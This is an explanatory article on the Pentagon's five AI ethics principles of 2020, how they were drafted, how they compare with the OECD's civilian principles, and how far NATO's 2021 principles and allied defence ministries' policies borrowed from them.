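# The Pentagon's AI ethics principles and their influence on NATO and allied policy

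## What are the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and how do they compare with civilian ones?

The Pentagon's AI ethics principles are five short statements on how the US Department of Defense (DoD) should build and use artificial intelligence. The department adopted them on 24 February 2020. Each is known by one adjective: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable or governable. The principles are policy, not law, and apply to everything the department does with AI, including combat, personnel decisions and maintenance.

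After the Pentagon published its principles, NATO agreed six of its own in October 2021, several allied defence ministries wrote policies on military AI, and in 2023 the United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration for other countries to endorse. Many of these texts resemble the Pentagon's, but it is harder to tell how much their drafters borrowed from it, because civilian bodies had already published similar lists. US policy changed in 2026, leaving allies with commitments that Washington had done much to promote.

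### How the principles arose

In July 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), an independent advisory committee chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose principles. The study took 15 months. The DIB's *AI Principles*, a short document of recommendations, reports that more than 100 experts contributed and the public submitted almost 200 pages of comments.

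A much longer supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains how the board developed the principles and the reasoning behind them. The board held closed sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. Attendees included a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and staff of Facebook, Google and OpenAI. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials scrutinized the draft.

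In August 2018 the department set up an informal working group of about 25 organisations to help the Defense Innovation Board, and it included officials from "close partner nations". The group met 13 times. The board's account of the process does not name the countries or record what their officials argued. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman 2021), a study of allied views for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also mentions these officials, and finds that the board thought about allies mainly in terms of American leadership on norms. Some allied governments therefore saw the principles before the Pentagon adopted them and may have helped shape them, but the record does not establish whether the ideas came from the Pentagon or its allies.

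The board issued its recommendations on 31 October 2019 (Klare, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Arms Control Association, 2019). Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them four months later, when the department was preparing to speed up its use of AI on the battlefield, according to Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a Pentagon office, was assigned to put the principles into practice.

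### What each principle requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the adopted wording in one sentence per principle. It does not explain the reasoning, which has to come from the DIB's supporting document on the draft.

*Responsible* means that DoD personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The DIB regarded an AI system as a tool with no legal or moral agency, so it assigned responsibility to people, in layers. The first layer is those who design, buy and test a system. Commanders and operators are then responsible for how they use it in combat, which presumes that they have enough training and information to make that choice. After the fighting, military justice deals with individuals, and the United States is responsible for breaches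 of international law.

The word "judgment" in the AI principle comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires that weapon designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Innovation Board quoted that sentence and called it "a standard to continue using". It also quoted American diplomats who had explained the loose word "appropriate" at UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2016. They argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, since it depends on what the weapon does, how close civilians are and how quickly the situation may change. The AI principle applies the phrase to all military AI and drops "the use of force", which makes it broader but also vaguer. It is unclear, for example, what level of judgment is appropriate for software that schedules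 engine repairs. The board's answer was that uses would vary greatly.

Under *equitable*, the department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. The DIB avoided the more usual word "fair" because the Pentagon does not want its fights to be fair. It expected the principle to matter more off the battlefield than on it. One of its examples was a promotion system trained on biased personnel records, which might repeat that bias. The word "unintended" leaves room for deliberate bias, since a targeting system ought to be biased towards enemy fighters and away from civilians.

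The *traceable* principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was built and how it works, and requires methods, data sources and documentation to be open to audit. The board suggested datasheets that record where training data came from, logs of who used a system and why, and reviews after deployment.

The *reliable* principle requires that each system have explicit, well-defined uses and that its safety, security and effectiveness be tested within those uses throughout its life. The DIB acknowledged that the usual test methods do not work for systems that keep learning after deployment, and wrote that testing several interacting AI systems in realistic conditions "may in fact be impossible".

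*Governable* means that a system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that there must be a way to disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. The DIB was worried about escalation at machine speed, and pointed to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges as a model. It did not demand a complete off switch for every system. It reasoned that the Pentagon might already use weapons without AI that nobody can call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?*, a 2019 news report reposted on a blog, says the board amended this principle at the last minute to stress deactivation by humans.

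### What changed between the draft and the adopted text

Stanley-Lockman called the two versions "largely similar", which is a fair description of their substance. But the small differences between them help show which text a later drafter used.

| Principle | DIB draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise "judgment" and answer for "outcomes" as well as use | "DoD personnel" exercise "judgment and care"; no mention of outcomes |
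| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would cause "harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias"; no mention of harm |
| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the system | "relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" within a "domain of use" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" within "defined uses" |
| Governable | "human or automated" deactivation on "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | ability to "disengage or deactivate" on "unintended behavior" |

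The press release gives no reasons for the edits. Some make the text stricter: "should" became "will" throughout, and the duty to understand a system now extends beyond technical experts, presumably to the people who operate it. Others weaken it. The commitment to avoid bias became one to minimize it, which is harder to clearly break because an organisation can minimize bias and still have plenty left. Removing "outcomes" is probably the most consequential change to the wording. Personnel remain responsible for using a system, but the sentence no longer covers the results of that use, although existing law on the conduct of war still does. The general phrase "unintended behavior" replaced the explicit mention of escalation, which had worried the board a good deal.

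A later document that uses the phrase "judgment and care", or refers to minimizing bias, therefore matches the February 2020 text, while one that makes people responsible for "outcomes" is closer to the October draft.

### The OECD's principles

The main civilian comparison is with the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019, five months before the DIB reported. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI and is not legally binding. Its five "values-based" principles apply to everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI, with no exception for armed forces. The United States approved it at the outset. By 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles, according to *Evolving with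 innovation* (2024), an OECD blog post on that year's update.

| DoD principle | Closest match in the OECD text of 2019 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Accountability; "capacity for human determination" | The DoD text names its own personnel and their judgment |
| Equitable | Fairness and non-discrimination; bias as a risk to manage | The OECD treats fairness as one of a long list of rights and values |
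| Traceable | Transparency and explainability; traceability of data, processes and decisions | The OECD wants people affected by a system to be able to challenge it |
| Reliable | Robustness, security and safety | The OECD also covers foreseeable misuse |
| Governable | No direct match until 2024 | Only the DoD text provides for switching off |
| (none) | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Absent from the DoD list |

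The Pentagon's and the OECD's principles both cover accountability, transparency and robustness, but the duties are owed to different people. Under the OECD's transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system should get enough plain information to contest the result. Under the Pentagon's, the department's own personnel should understand the system. "Transparent" can therefore mean quite different things in the two lists. This is not surprising, since no one expects an army to explain a targeting recommendation to the person targeted.

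The civilian text also covers human rights, privacy, labour rights, inclusion of underrepresented groups and protection of the natural environment, which the military one does not. The DIB discussed privacy at some length under "equitable", mostly with the Pentagon's own staff in mind, but it did not reach the wording of the principle. According to its blog post, the OECD preferred specific terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" to "ethical" because ethics vary between cultures. The Pentagon called its principles ethical but kept the word "fair" out of them.

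In 2019 and 2020, the clearest difference between the military principles and civilian ones was the military provision for shutting down a system that misbehaves. The OECD's 2019 text noted, in a definition, that operators may decide to retire a system at any point, but it did not require a means of stopping one. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, as revised in May 2024, calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". A shutdown clause is therefore decent evidence that a text from 2021 drew on military principles, but much weaker evidence for a text from 2025. The underlying idea was not originally military, since the DIB cited civilian machine-learning research on designing systems that operators can safely interrupt.

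### Where the law comes in

The OECD's AI principles call on those who build and run AI to respect the rule of law, while the Pentagon's list has no principle on lawfulness. The U.S. Department of Defense presented its principles as an addition to existing law: the Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (the federal statutes on the armed forces), treaties, and international humanitarian law, which American documents call the law of war. In the DIB's view, these rules mostly apply regardless of the technology in use, and they bind people rather than machines. A weapon with AI in it needs the same legal review as one without, and a commander must still refrain from using a weapon that selects its own targets if it is likely to cause excessive harm to civilians. On that reasoning, a sixth principle on lawfulness would have told DoD personnel nothing new. An alliance of states with differing legal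 obligations might have more reason to include one, as NATO did in 2021.

The European Union, by contrast, has largely left defence out of its civilian AI rules. Its expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, sets out seven requirements for AI in general, such as human oversight and privacy. The guidelines list lethal autonomous weapons as a serious concern but include no separate rules for armed forces. The binding AI Act of 2024 excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but covers products sold for both military and civilian use. European defence ministries therefore have no EU AI statute to apply to purely military systems, which leaves more room for voluntary principles, whether their own or an ally's. Civilian ideas still reach the ministries by other routes. Stanley-Lockman found that where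 allied approaches diverged, they did so mainly in which civilian notions of accountability and trust each had brought into its defence framework.

### Resemblance and influence

In *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, Anand and Deng (2023) surveyed official AI principles for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). They first found 11 sets from intergovernmental organisations. Two of these dealt specifically with defence, one from NATO and the other from a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. They used the 11 sets to build a common list of principles with brief definitions. They then searched all 193 UN member states for officially adopted sets that were written for defence or did not exclude it, and refined the list as they went.

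Twenty-six states had such a set of principles. Twelve belonged to the UN's Western European and Others Group and 11 to the Asia-Pacific Group, with none in Africa. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had principles specifically for defence. France, Australia and Canada had road maps, risk guidelines or assessment frameworks for military AI, but Anand and Deng left these out because they were comparing principles one to one. The count of two therefore understates how many militaries had thought about the matter.

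The UNIDIR comparison is good evidence of how few military models existed, because it had to draw mostly on civilian texts. According to Stanley-Lockman, the United States was still the only country to have adopted AI principles for defence in August 2021, two months before NATO agreed its own, so a drafter who wanted a national military example had only that one. But the comparison cannot show who copied whom. Its sources are mostly civilian, and its definitions record the "lowest common denominator" of what states and organisations meant by a term, which leaves out the unusual phrasings that would reveal borrowing.

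The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the Pentagon's principles, stated in a footnote that it chose the word "traceable" to align with the OECD's principles. Its draft of "reliable" also asked for safety, security and robustness across a system's "entire life cycle", much as the OECD had already asked for systems that were "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". This strong resemblance does not prove that the board borrowed the wording, although the board and its staff had surveyed existing civilian principles before they wrote. The department then replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness", which moved the adopted text slightly further from the OECD's wording.

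An allied policy that calls for traceable and robust AI may therefore owe nothing to Washington. Both words could have come from the OECD, whose principles most NATO members had endorsed before the Pentagon had any. Even "appropriate levels of human judgment" had been in circulation since 2012, and American diplomats were defending it to other governments by 2016. Showing influence requires either a record that the drafters worked with the Pentagon's text or its officials, or wording that no earlier source had. A shared belief in accountability doesn't show influence, but use of the words "and care", which were added between October 2019 and February 2020, would be much better evidence of it.

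## How much of NATO's 2021 principles came from the Pentagon's?

NATO defence ministers agreed six Principles of Responsible Use on 21 October 2021, as part of what NATO (2021) called its first AI strategy. One includes the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Pentagon added the words "and care" to its own principles in February 2020, so NATO's drafters very probably consulted the adopted American text.

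Much of the other wording matches too. The table compares NATO's public summary of its strategy with the text the U.S. Department of Defense adopted.

| NATO principle | Wording shared with the DoD principles | What NATO changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | None | New principle: national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law |
| Responsibility and accountability | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "clear human responsibility" replaces the responsibility of "DoD personnel" |
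| Explainability and traceability | "methodologies, sources, and procedures" (DoD: "methodologies, data sources, and design procedure") | AI must be "appropriately understandable"; adds verification and validation by NATO or national bodies |
| Reliability | "explicit, well-defined" uses; "testing and assurance" across the "entire" life cycle | "robustness" replaces "effectiveness"; adds certification |
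| Governability | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences"; disengagement or deactivation after "unintended" behaviour | Adds "appropriate human-machine interaction"; deactivation becomes one example of a possible response |
| Bias mitigation | Steps to minimise "unintended bias" | "Proactive" steps replace "deliberate" ones; data sets are covered by name |

NATO's list also follows nearly the same order as the Pentagon's, except that it adds lawfulness and puts bias last instead of second.

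A small slip in NATO's reliability principle is especially good evidence that NATO adapted the Pentagon's text. Like the other five NATO principles, it is about "AI applications", but it goes on to require testing of "such capabilities" without having mentioned any. The phrase makes sense in the Pentagon's version, which begins with "the Department's AI capabilities". The Defense Innovation Board's draft of October 2019 referred to "AI systems" instead. NATO does write of "an AI capability" elsewhere in the strategy, so this could be loose drafting, but the simpler explanation is that someone edited the adopted American text and missed a word.

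NATO's use of "robustness" suggests a source other than the Pentagon's final principles, since the Pentagon had dropped that word from the board's draft. NATO's drafters may have consulted that draft or preferred the OECD's civilian term.

NATO's introduction to the principles also has an American precedent. It bases them on "existing and widely accepted ethical, legal, and policy commitments" under which the alliance has operated and will continue to operate. Two years earlier, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that its principles arose from "existing and widely accepted ethical and legal commitments". In a 2022 article for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Merel Ekelhof, a foreign exchange officer at the Pentagon, described the DoD principles with almost exactly the same sentence as NATO's. Her article came out after NATO's strategy, so she may have taken the sentence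 from NATO, or both may have used an older Pentagon document.

### What NATO added

NATO's largest addition to the Pentagon's list is the principle of lawfulness. NATO names both international humanitarian law and human rights law but qualifies them with "as applicable", which is useful because its members have not all accepted the same treaties.

NATO also added explainability, a common term in civilian AI policy. The Pentagon requires "relevant personnel" to understand a system, while NATO requires the system to be understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree. Because NATO doesn't specify who should be able to understand the system, its requirement is harder to check, though it sounds more demanding.

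The principle on responsibility has a similar gap. The Pentagon could assign responsibility to its own personnel. But most people who would use AI in a NATO operation serve in national forces, so the alliance wrote that "clear human responsibility shall apply" without saying whose responsibility it would be.

NATO's strategy is more specific about bias than the Pentagon's principle, which mentions no traits. A later paragraph of the strategy commits the allies to minimising biases against "individual traits, such as gender, ethnicity or personal attributes". NATO also promised to carry out risk or impact assessments before deploying AI, and wrote "NATO and/or national certification procedures" into the reliability principle.

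### Where the ideas and the wording came from

NATO began its own work on the ethics of new technology before the Pentagon had any AI principles. In 2018 General Denis Mercier, who led the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, briefed its senior civilian and military leaders. According to Stanley-Lockman, he warned that legal, ethical and political differences between allies could "endanger our capacity to operate together". A technology roadmap followed in late 2019 and listed legal and ethical norms among its concerns. In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed a broader strategy on emerging technologies, which called for separate plans on each technology, starting with AI.

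Before NATO published its principles, an article from CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, made the same practical argument. It warned that one ally might field a system that another could not accept, which might make a joint operation impossible. It called for shared principles informed by the Pentagon, the EU and others.

According to Stanley-Lockman, NATO's Science and Technology Organization was already stressing explainability, collaboration between humans and AI, and standards for validation and accreditation. These match NATO's additions to the American text fairly closely. The organization's researchers also used the term "meaningful human control", which the principles leave out. Oktenli (2026) points out in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that the United States rejects that phrase. NATO takes decisions by consensus, so American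 objections may explain why the principles refer to "appropriate human-machine interaction" instead, although no drafter is on record as saying so.

NATO's strategy attributes the principles to "Allied approaches and relevant work in applicable international fora" and notes that some allies already had national principles, but it does not name the Pentagon.

In an article that NATO (2020) published 11 months before the ministers met, the deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit described national principles, together with 11 guiding principles from UN talks on autonomous weapons, as "a baseline for further consultations among Allies". The article's example of a national principle was governability, which it linked to the ability "to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate". The article did not name the country, but the wording is the Pentagon's, and by Stanley-Lockman's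 count the United States was still the only country with adopted principles for defence nine months after it was published. So NATO staff were working with the American text while they prepared the alliance's policy.

The same article shows how easily Pentagon language reached NATO. Apart from spelling, its definition of AI, which is more than 30 words long, differs from the one in the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy by only one word ("typically" instead of "normally"). The article credits the definition to a NATO report on technology trends. It also sorts military AI into enterprise, mission support and operational uses. These categories come from a study of the Pentagon by the RAND think tank, and NATO's 2021 strategy uses them too.

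NATO also had civilian contacts. In July 2021, while staff were finalising the strategy, Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană appeared on a panel with the head of the OECD and the EU's ambassador to Washington, at an event hosted by a US government commission on AI (NATO, 2021). Geoană talked about cooperation with the OECD and the EU, but NATO's report does not suggest that either helped to write the principles.

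American officials have been more willing than NATO to discuss the connection. Heather Roff, the main author of the Defense Innovation Board's principles, spoke in a personal capacity at a Brookings Institution webinar, *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), three months after NATO published its strategy. She recalled that the board had coordinated with allies and hoped for a "norm cascade", in which other countries would adopt similar norms, and she was pleased to see it happening. Her account is good evidence of what the board intended, but weaker evidence of what NATO's drafters did.

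In June 2023 Michael Horowitz, a senior Pentagon policy official, said of the similarity between the two sets of principles that "that's not an accident". Clark, in *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, reports the remark as an example of American leadership. But Horowitz then attributed the similarity to "common values and perspective", which could have produced similar principles without any borrowing. When the Pentagon adopted its list, General Jack Shanahan, the head of JAIC, had similarly said he found from talking to European allies that "we have much in common" on the safe and ethical use of military AI, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*.

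Shared values can explain why both lists include reliability, but not why both require "explicit, well-defined" uses or why NATO's version contains a stray "such capabilities". The Pentagon's text was almost certainly the main source for the wording of five of the six principles. Its influence on NATO's decision to have principles at all looks much weaker, given Mercier's warning in 2018. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, gives Washington a larger role and argues that allied cohesion on the subject depended on American leadership. That may be right about the politics, but the brief does not cover how NATO drafted the text.

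### From principles to checks

David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, said in December 2021 that "principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He planned test centres alongside universities, where allies developing AI could check it against common protocols and standards. He hoped that if 30 countries started by holding industry to those standards, the standards might spread further.

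Michael Street, who led data science at NATO's communications agency, described the same problem from an engineer's perspective at the Brookings Institution webinar. His team could measure a system's accuracy, but it also needed a way to show that the system complied with the principles. The team was turning its existing practice into a methodical process so that staff could look back at each pilot project and confirm that "we have a tick for all of these".

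In October 2022 NATO defence ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. According to NATO's founding summary, the board's three main jobs are to write toolkits, guide NATO's own bodies, and help allies that want it. Its most important product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI, in the form of a "process standard" for judging how an organisation builds and manages a system.

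The board's powers are modest. NATO project leaders periodically assess their own compliance, and NATO bodies must follow the certification standard once it exists. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has said that the board sets limits as well as giving guidance, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. But allies, whose national forces would do most of the fighting, can use or ignore the board's work, including any limits it sets.

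NATO began work on its AI certification standard on 7 February 2023, with a deadline of the end of that year (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard*, 2023). In a May 2024 presentation, an adviser at NATO headquarters still described turning the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits as the board's task (Nguyen, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, 2024).

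NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. It keeps the six principles, and the revisions mainly address generative AI, which had spread widely since 2021. In the strategy, NATO calls for more assessment templates and review processes, and for an alliance-wide system of testing and validation. NATO also states, nearly three years after van Weel promised verification, that it "needs to strengthen its understanding" of which testers and certification bodies are available.

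NATO has made some progress on the practical side:

- **Test centres.** The alliance's innovation accelerator, DIANA, has had a network of 182 test centres in 28 allied countries since March 2024, double the previous number. They serve start-ups in many fields, not only AI.
- **Data quality.** In August 2025 NATO (2025) described a common method for measuring the accuracy, completeness and consistency of data, which it had aligned with the principles.
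- **Trials.** A NATO test range in Latvia for uncrewed systems began its first testing and validation campaign in March 2026.

The certification standard is harder to find. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, an official overview with a detailed timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, records the meeting that began work on the standard but not its completion. NATO could have finished the standard without announcing it, but that would be odd because it was meant to help companies across the alliance check their own projects.

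Adoption of new technology has moved faster. In 2025 NATO leaders endorsed a plan to bring it into allied forces within 24 months. By 2026 the alliance's version of the Maven Smart System, a platform that connects command systems and can run AI models from several companies, had reached full technical operational capability. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* reports that the system also received full security accreditation, which is separate from a check of compliance with the six principles.

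### Whose threshold governs a shared system?

Even a finished standard might not solve the problem Mercier raised in 2018. Oktenli argues that NATO has made its machines interoperable without agreeing on who may authorise them to act. Suppose several allies link their sensors and weapons in a network that can find and strike a target faster than a person can review the decision. One ally requires a human to approve every strike, another allows autonomous strikes inside a pre-approved area, and a third treats the same strike as routine self-defence. All three could endorse the principles of accountability and governability, but those principles do not determine which rule applies.

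Allies have different national policies on autonomous weapons. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control, while the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". If a shared network strikes under the looser rule, the stricter ally may learn afterwards that it took part in something its own rules forbid. NATO has not settled whether responsibility would then fall on the country that owned the weapon, the country whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network.

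One reply is that a coalition has a commander whose job is to decide such things. Oktenli answers that these systems are valuable because they act faster than a commander can deliberate, whereas NATO's targeting doctrine assumes a sequence of deliberate decisions. This is a fair point about individual strikes, but a commander can still decide before the operation which systems may fire, where and at what. Oktenli's own list of responsible parties includes the commander who set the threshold. This still leaves open whether every ally agreed to that setting, and whether the network can apply different rules to different members' weapons.

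NATO could also answer that it never meant the principles to do this. The 2021 strategy calls them a baseline for more detailed practices, and Street noted in 2022 that the alliance has no attack capabilities of its own and only coordinates those of its members. But that leaves the hardest cases to national governments, which can choose whether to use the Review Board's guidance.

Oktenli proposes that each ally declare its threshold in machine-readable form before it joins a shared system. The system would apply the strictest threshold by default and record which one it used, and allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. This would protect cautious governments from being drawn into strikes they had not authorised, but it would also let the most cautious member slow everyone else down, including in defence against a fast attack. Stanley-Lockman raised a related concern in 2021, that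 if some allies hold back systems on ethical grounds, others may feel they are carrying more than their share of the risk to life.

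## Did allied defence ministries follow the Pentagon's principles?

Britain and Australia have each adopted five AI principles for defence, as the Pentagon did, but neither copied the American list. Canada looks to NATO's principles and to its own government's civilian rules. France published a defence AI strategy before the Defense Innovation Board had reported, and German engineers tried out an EU checklist. All five countries joined a forum that JAIC set up to discuss responsible AI with allies.

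### The AI Partnership for Defense

JAIC held the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense on 15 and 16 September 2020, seven months after the Pentagon adopted its principles. Breaking Defense reported that about 100 officials from 13 countries met online, about 20 of them American. The other 12 countries were Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Finland and Sweden. JAIC had been in touch with 40 to 50 friendly countries, and these 12 had responded most enthusiastically. They were probably already sympathetic to the American approach, which makes it harder to credit the forum with any later agreement.

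According to JAIC (2020), the two-day forum focused on how to define ethical principles and apply them while building AI systems. The Pentagon's list, then still the only national one for defence, was the obvious example to discuss. JAIC also hoped the forum would lead to data-sharing tools and joint development of AI.

The next meetings covered more practical subjects. In January 2021 the delegations discussed preparing data for AI (Nextgov's *Pentagon's AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation* (2021)). In May they discussed recruiting and training staff, and Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined, bringing the membership to 16. Stephanie Culberson, who led JAIC's international work, said at the time that interoperability required "a shared ethical framework to drive responsible AI" (JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue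 for Defense* (2021)).

Britain hosted the fourth meeting, the first that the United States did not host. The meeting was about governance, including standards, regulation and risk management, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021). JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue* dates it to 20 and 21 October 2021. It ended on the day NATO ministers agreed their six principles, too late to have influenced NATO's text. The earlier meetings could have influenced the text, since most of the NATO members in the forum had belonged from the start.

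The forum continued after the Pentagon merged JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Norway co-hosted a meeting on data quality in June 2023, and another meeting in April 2024 covered buying AI. In October 2024 the members met in person for the first time, in Virginia, and returned to responsible AI. They held panels and tabletop exercises on putting it into practice, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024).

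The results are unclear. The American and British announcements describe exchanges of good practice but no joint principles, technical standard or data-sharing agreement. CDAO praised the "confidential setting" of the Virginia meeting, so officials may well have exchanged unpublished drafts. The Pentagon has also given allies practical material more openly. In March 2024 an American official reported "incredibly positive feedback" from allied countries on the effort to share tools and best practices, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

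The forum's eleventh meeting, on 25 June 2025, appears to be the latest that the Pentagon has announced. It covered choosing uses for AI and getting results from them, and the forum still had 16 members (CDAO, 2025). By November 2026 the Pentagon had renamed the office that runs the forum the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's head said existing partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". But the forum may be dormant, given that JAIC originally aimed for three meetings a year and the office has removed basic information about its priorities and staff from its website.

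### Allied views in 2021

Stanley-Lockman's August 2021 study, the best survey of allied thinking from the forum's early period, sorted six allies into three groups. France and Australia had "articulated" views on ethical military AI, Britain and Canada had "emerging" ones, and Germany and the Netherlands had "nascent" ones. The study left out Japan and South Korea because they had published nothing on the subject, although both had attended the forum's first meeting.

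These labels reflect how much each country had made public, not how closely it followed the Pentagon's principles. France, for example, was in the most advanced group but had one of the most distinctive approaches.

Stanley-Lockman also found that many allies were trying to "emulate or differentiate" their approaches from the DoD principles. This is good evidence that allied officials had them in mind. It is less useful for judging influence, because it groups countries trying to follow the principles with countries trying to depart from them, without identifying either.

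### France, Germany and the Netherlands

France published its defence AI strategy in September 2019, a month before the Defense Innovation Board issued its recommendations, so it could not have copied the finished principles. The strategy's central idea is "controlled AI". The French word behind "controlled", *maîtrise*, means harnessing and governing a technology, which is broader than keeping a human in charge of a weapon.

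Some of France's plans resembled the principles the Pentagon later adopted. The armed forces ministry planned to rate how critical each AI function was and to set requirements for safety, security and explainability accordingly. It also wanted records of algorithms and training data, similar to those required under the Pentagon's "traceable" principle.

France also wanted those records because it aimed to escape what the strategy called the "stranglehold on AI exerted by China and the United States". Stanley-Lockman points out that restrictions on data from a foreign supplier could make a system "uncontrolled" in the French sense. An American product could therefore meet all five DoD principles and still be unacceptable to France.

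The first mandate of France's Defence Ethics Committee, set up in January 2020, covered autonomous weapons and soldiers enhanced by technology, but not AI as a separate subject. The committee argued that troops must still be able to do their jobs if the technology fails. Senior French officers have asked whether it is ethical for one side in a war to bear far less risk than the other, a question the Pentagon's principles do not address. It matters in France because army doctrine gives soldiers the responsibility to kill "at the risk of" their own lives.

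In Germany, the foreign ministry, not the defence ministry, led work on military AI and international security. Public debate was mostly about autonomous weapons, so questions such as how to test decision-support software got little attention. Industry took up some of those questions. Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute set up a group to study the ethics of the Future Combat Air System, a planned network of crewed and uncrewed aircraft for Germany, France and Spain.

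The group had no German or European military framework to apply, so it tested the EU's civilian checklist for trustworthy AI. Engineers identified eight uses of AI in the system, including target recognition and flight control, and found most of the checklist's questions relevant. They considered three of the uses ethically "relatively uncritical": cyber security, operator training and reducing lifetime costs. Stanley-Lockman notes that the Pentagon would disagree about cyber security, because security is part of what makes a system reliable. The exercise was not government policy, although officials from both ministries sat on the group's expert panel. It suggests that the Pentagon's principles were not the obvious starting point for engineers in Germany, even about a year after their adoption.

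The Dutch defence ministry had sent an exchange officer to the Pentagon's JAIC to work on shared approaches to responsible AI. The officer was probably Merel Ekelhof, whose 2022 article used NATO's wording to describe the DoD principles. Yet by August 2021 the Dutch had published no principles of their own. A report from TNO, the Dutch defence research agency, listed risks such as error and loss of control but gave the ministry no guidance on dealing with them.

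Stanley-Lockman suggested that smaller allies might be waiting for a multilateral position before writing national ones. NATO provided one two months later. France, Germany and the Netherlands all accepted its six principles, which included much of the Pentagon's wording, without having to put any of it in a national document.

### Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its AI principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Anand and Deng's UN survey includes only two national sets of principles for defence, Britain's and the Pentagon's. The ministry wrote its principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a civilian government body, and consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) also describes the principles as the product of that partnership.

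The British policy names neither the DoD principles nor NATO's. However, Ekelhof, who was then working at the Pentagon's JAIC, sat in a personal capacity on the 15-member panel that scrutinised the drafts.

Some of the wording is also similar. Britain requires AI systems to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", while the Pentagon requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of them. The British phrase is closer to the Pentagon's adopted text than to the Defense Innovation Board's draft. Britain's principle on bias is closer to NATO's, since both call for "proactive" action and have "mitigation" in their titles. Britain was helping to agree NATO's principles while it drafted its own, so either side could have borrowed from the other.

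The differences are larger. Britain's first principle, "human-centricity", requires the ministry to consider the effects of AI on everyone involved, including the targets of military action. The Pentagon's list has no equivalent. Britain also makes people accountable for the "outcomes" of AI systems, a word the Pentagon removed from its own draft. The British list has no counterpart to the Pentagon's "governable" principle. It requires clearly defined human control, but does not require that a system be able to detect unintended consequences or that anyone be able to switch it off.

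The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, turns the principles into internal rules:

- **Risk ratings.** Every use of AI must have an ethical risk rating. The two highest ratings require approval from the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, from ministers.
- **Named officers.** Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.
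- **Yearly statements.** Each of these organisations must send the ministry's leadership an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that others can audit.
- **Withdrawal.** Staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable limits, until the right level of management has reviewed it.

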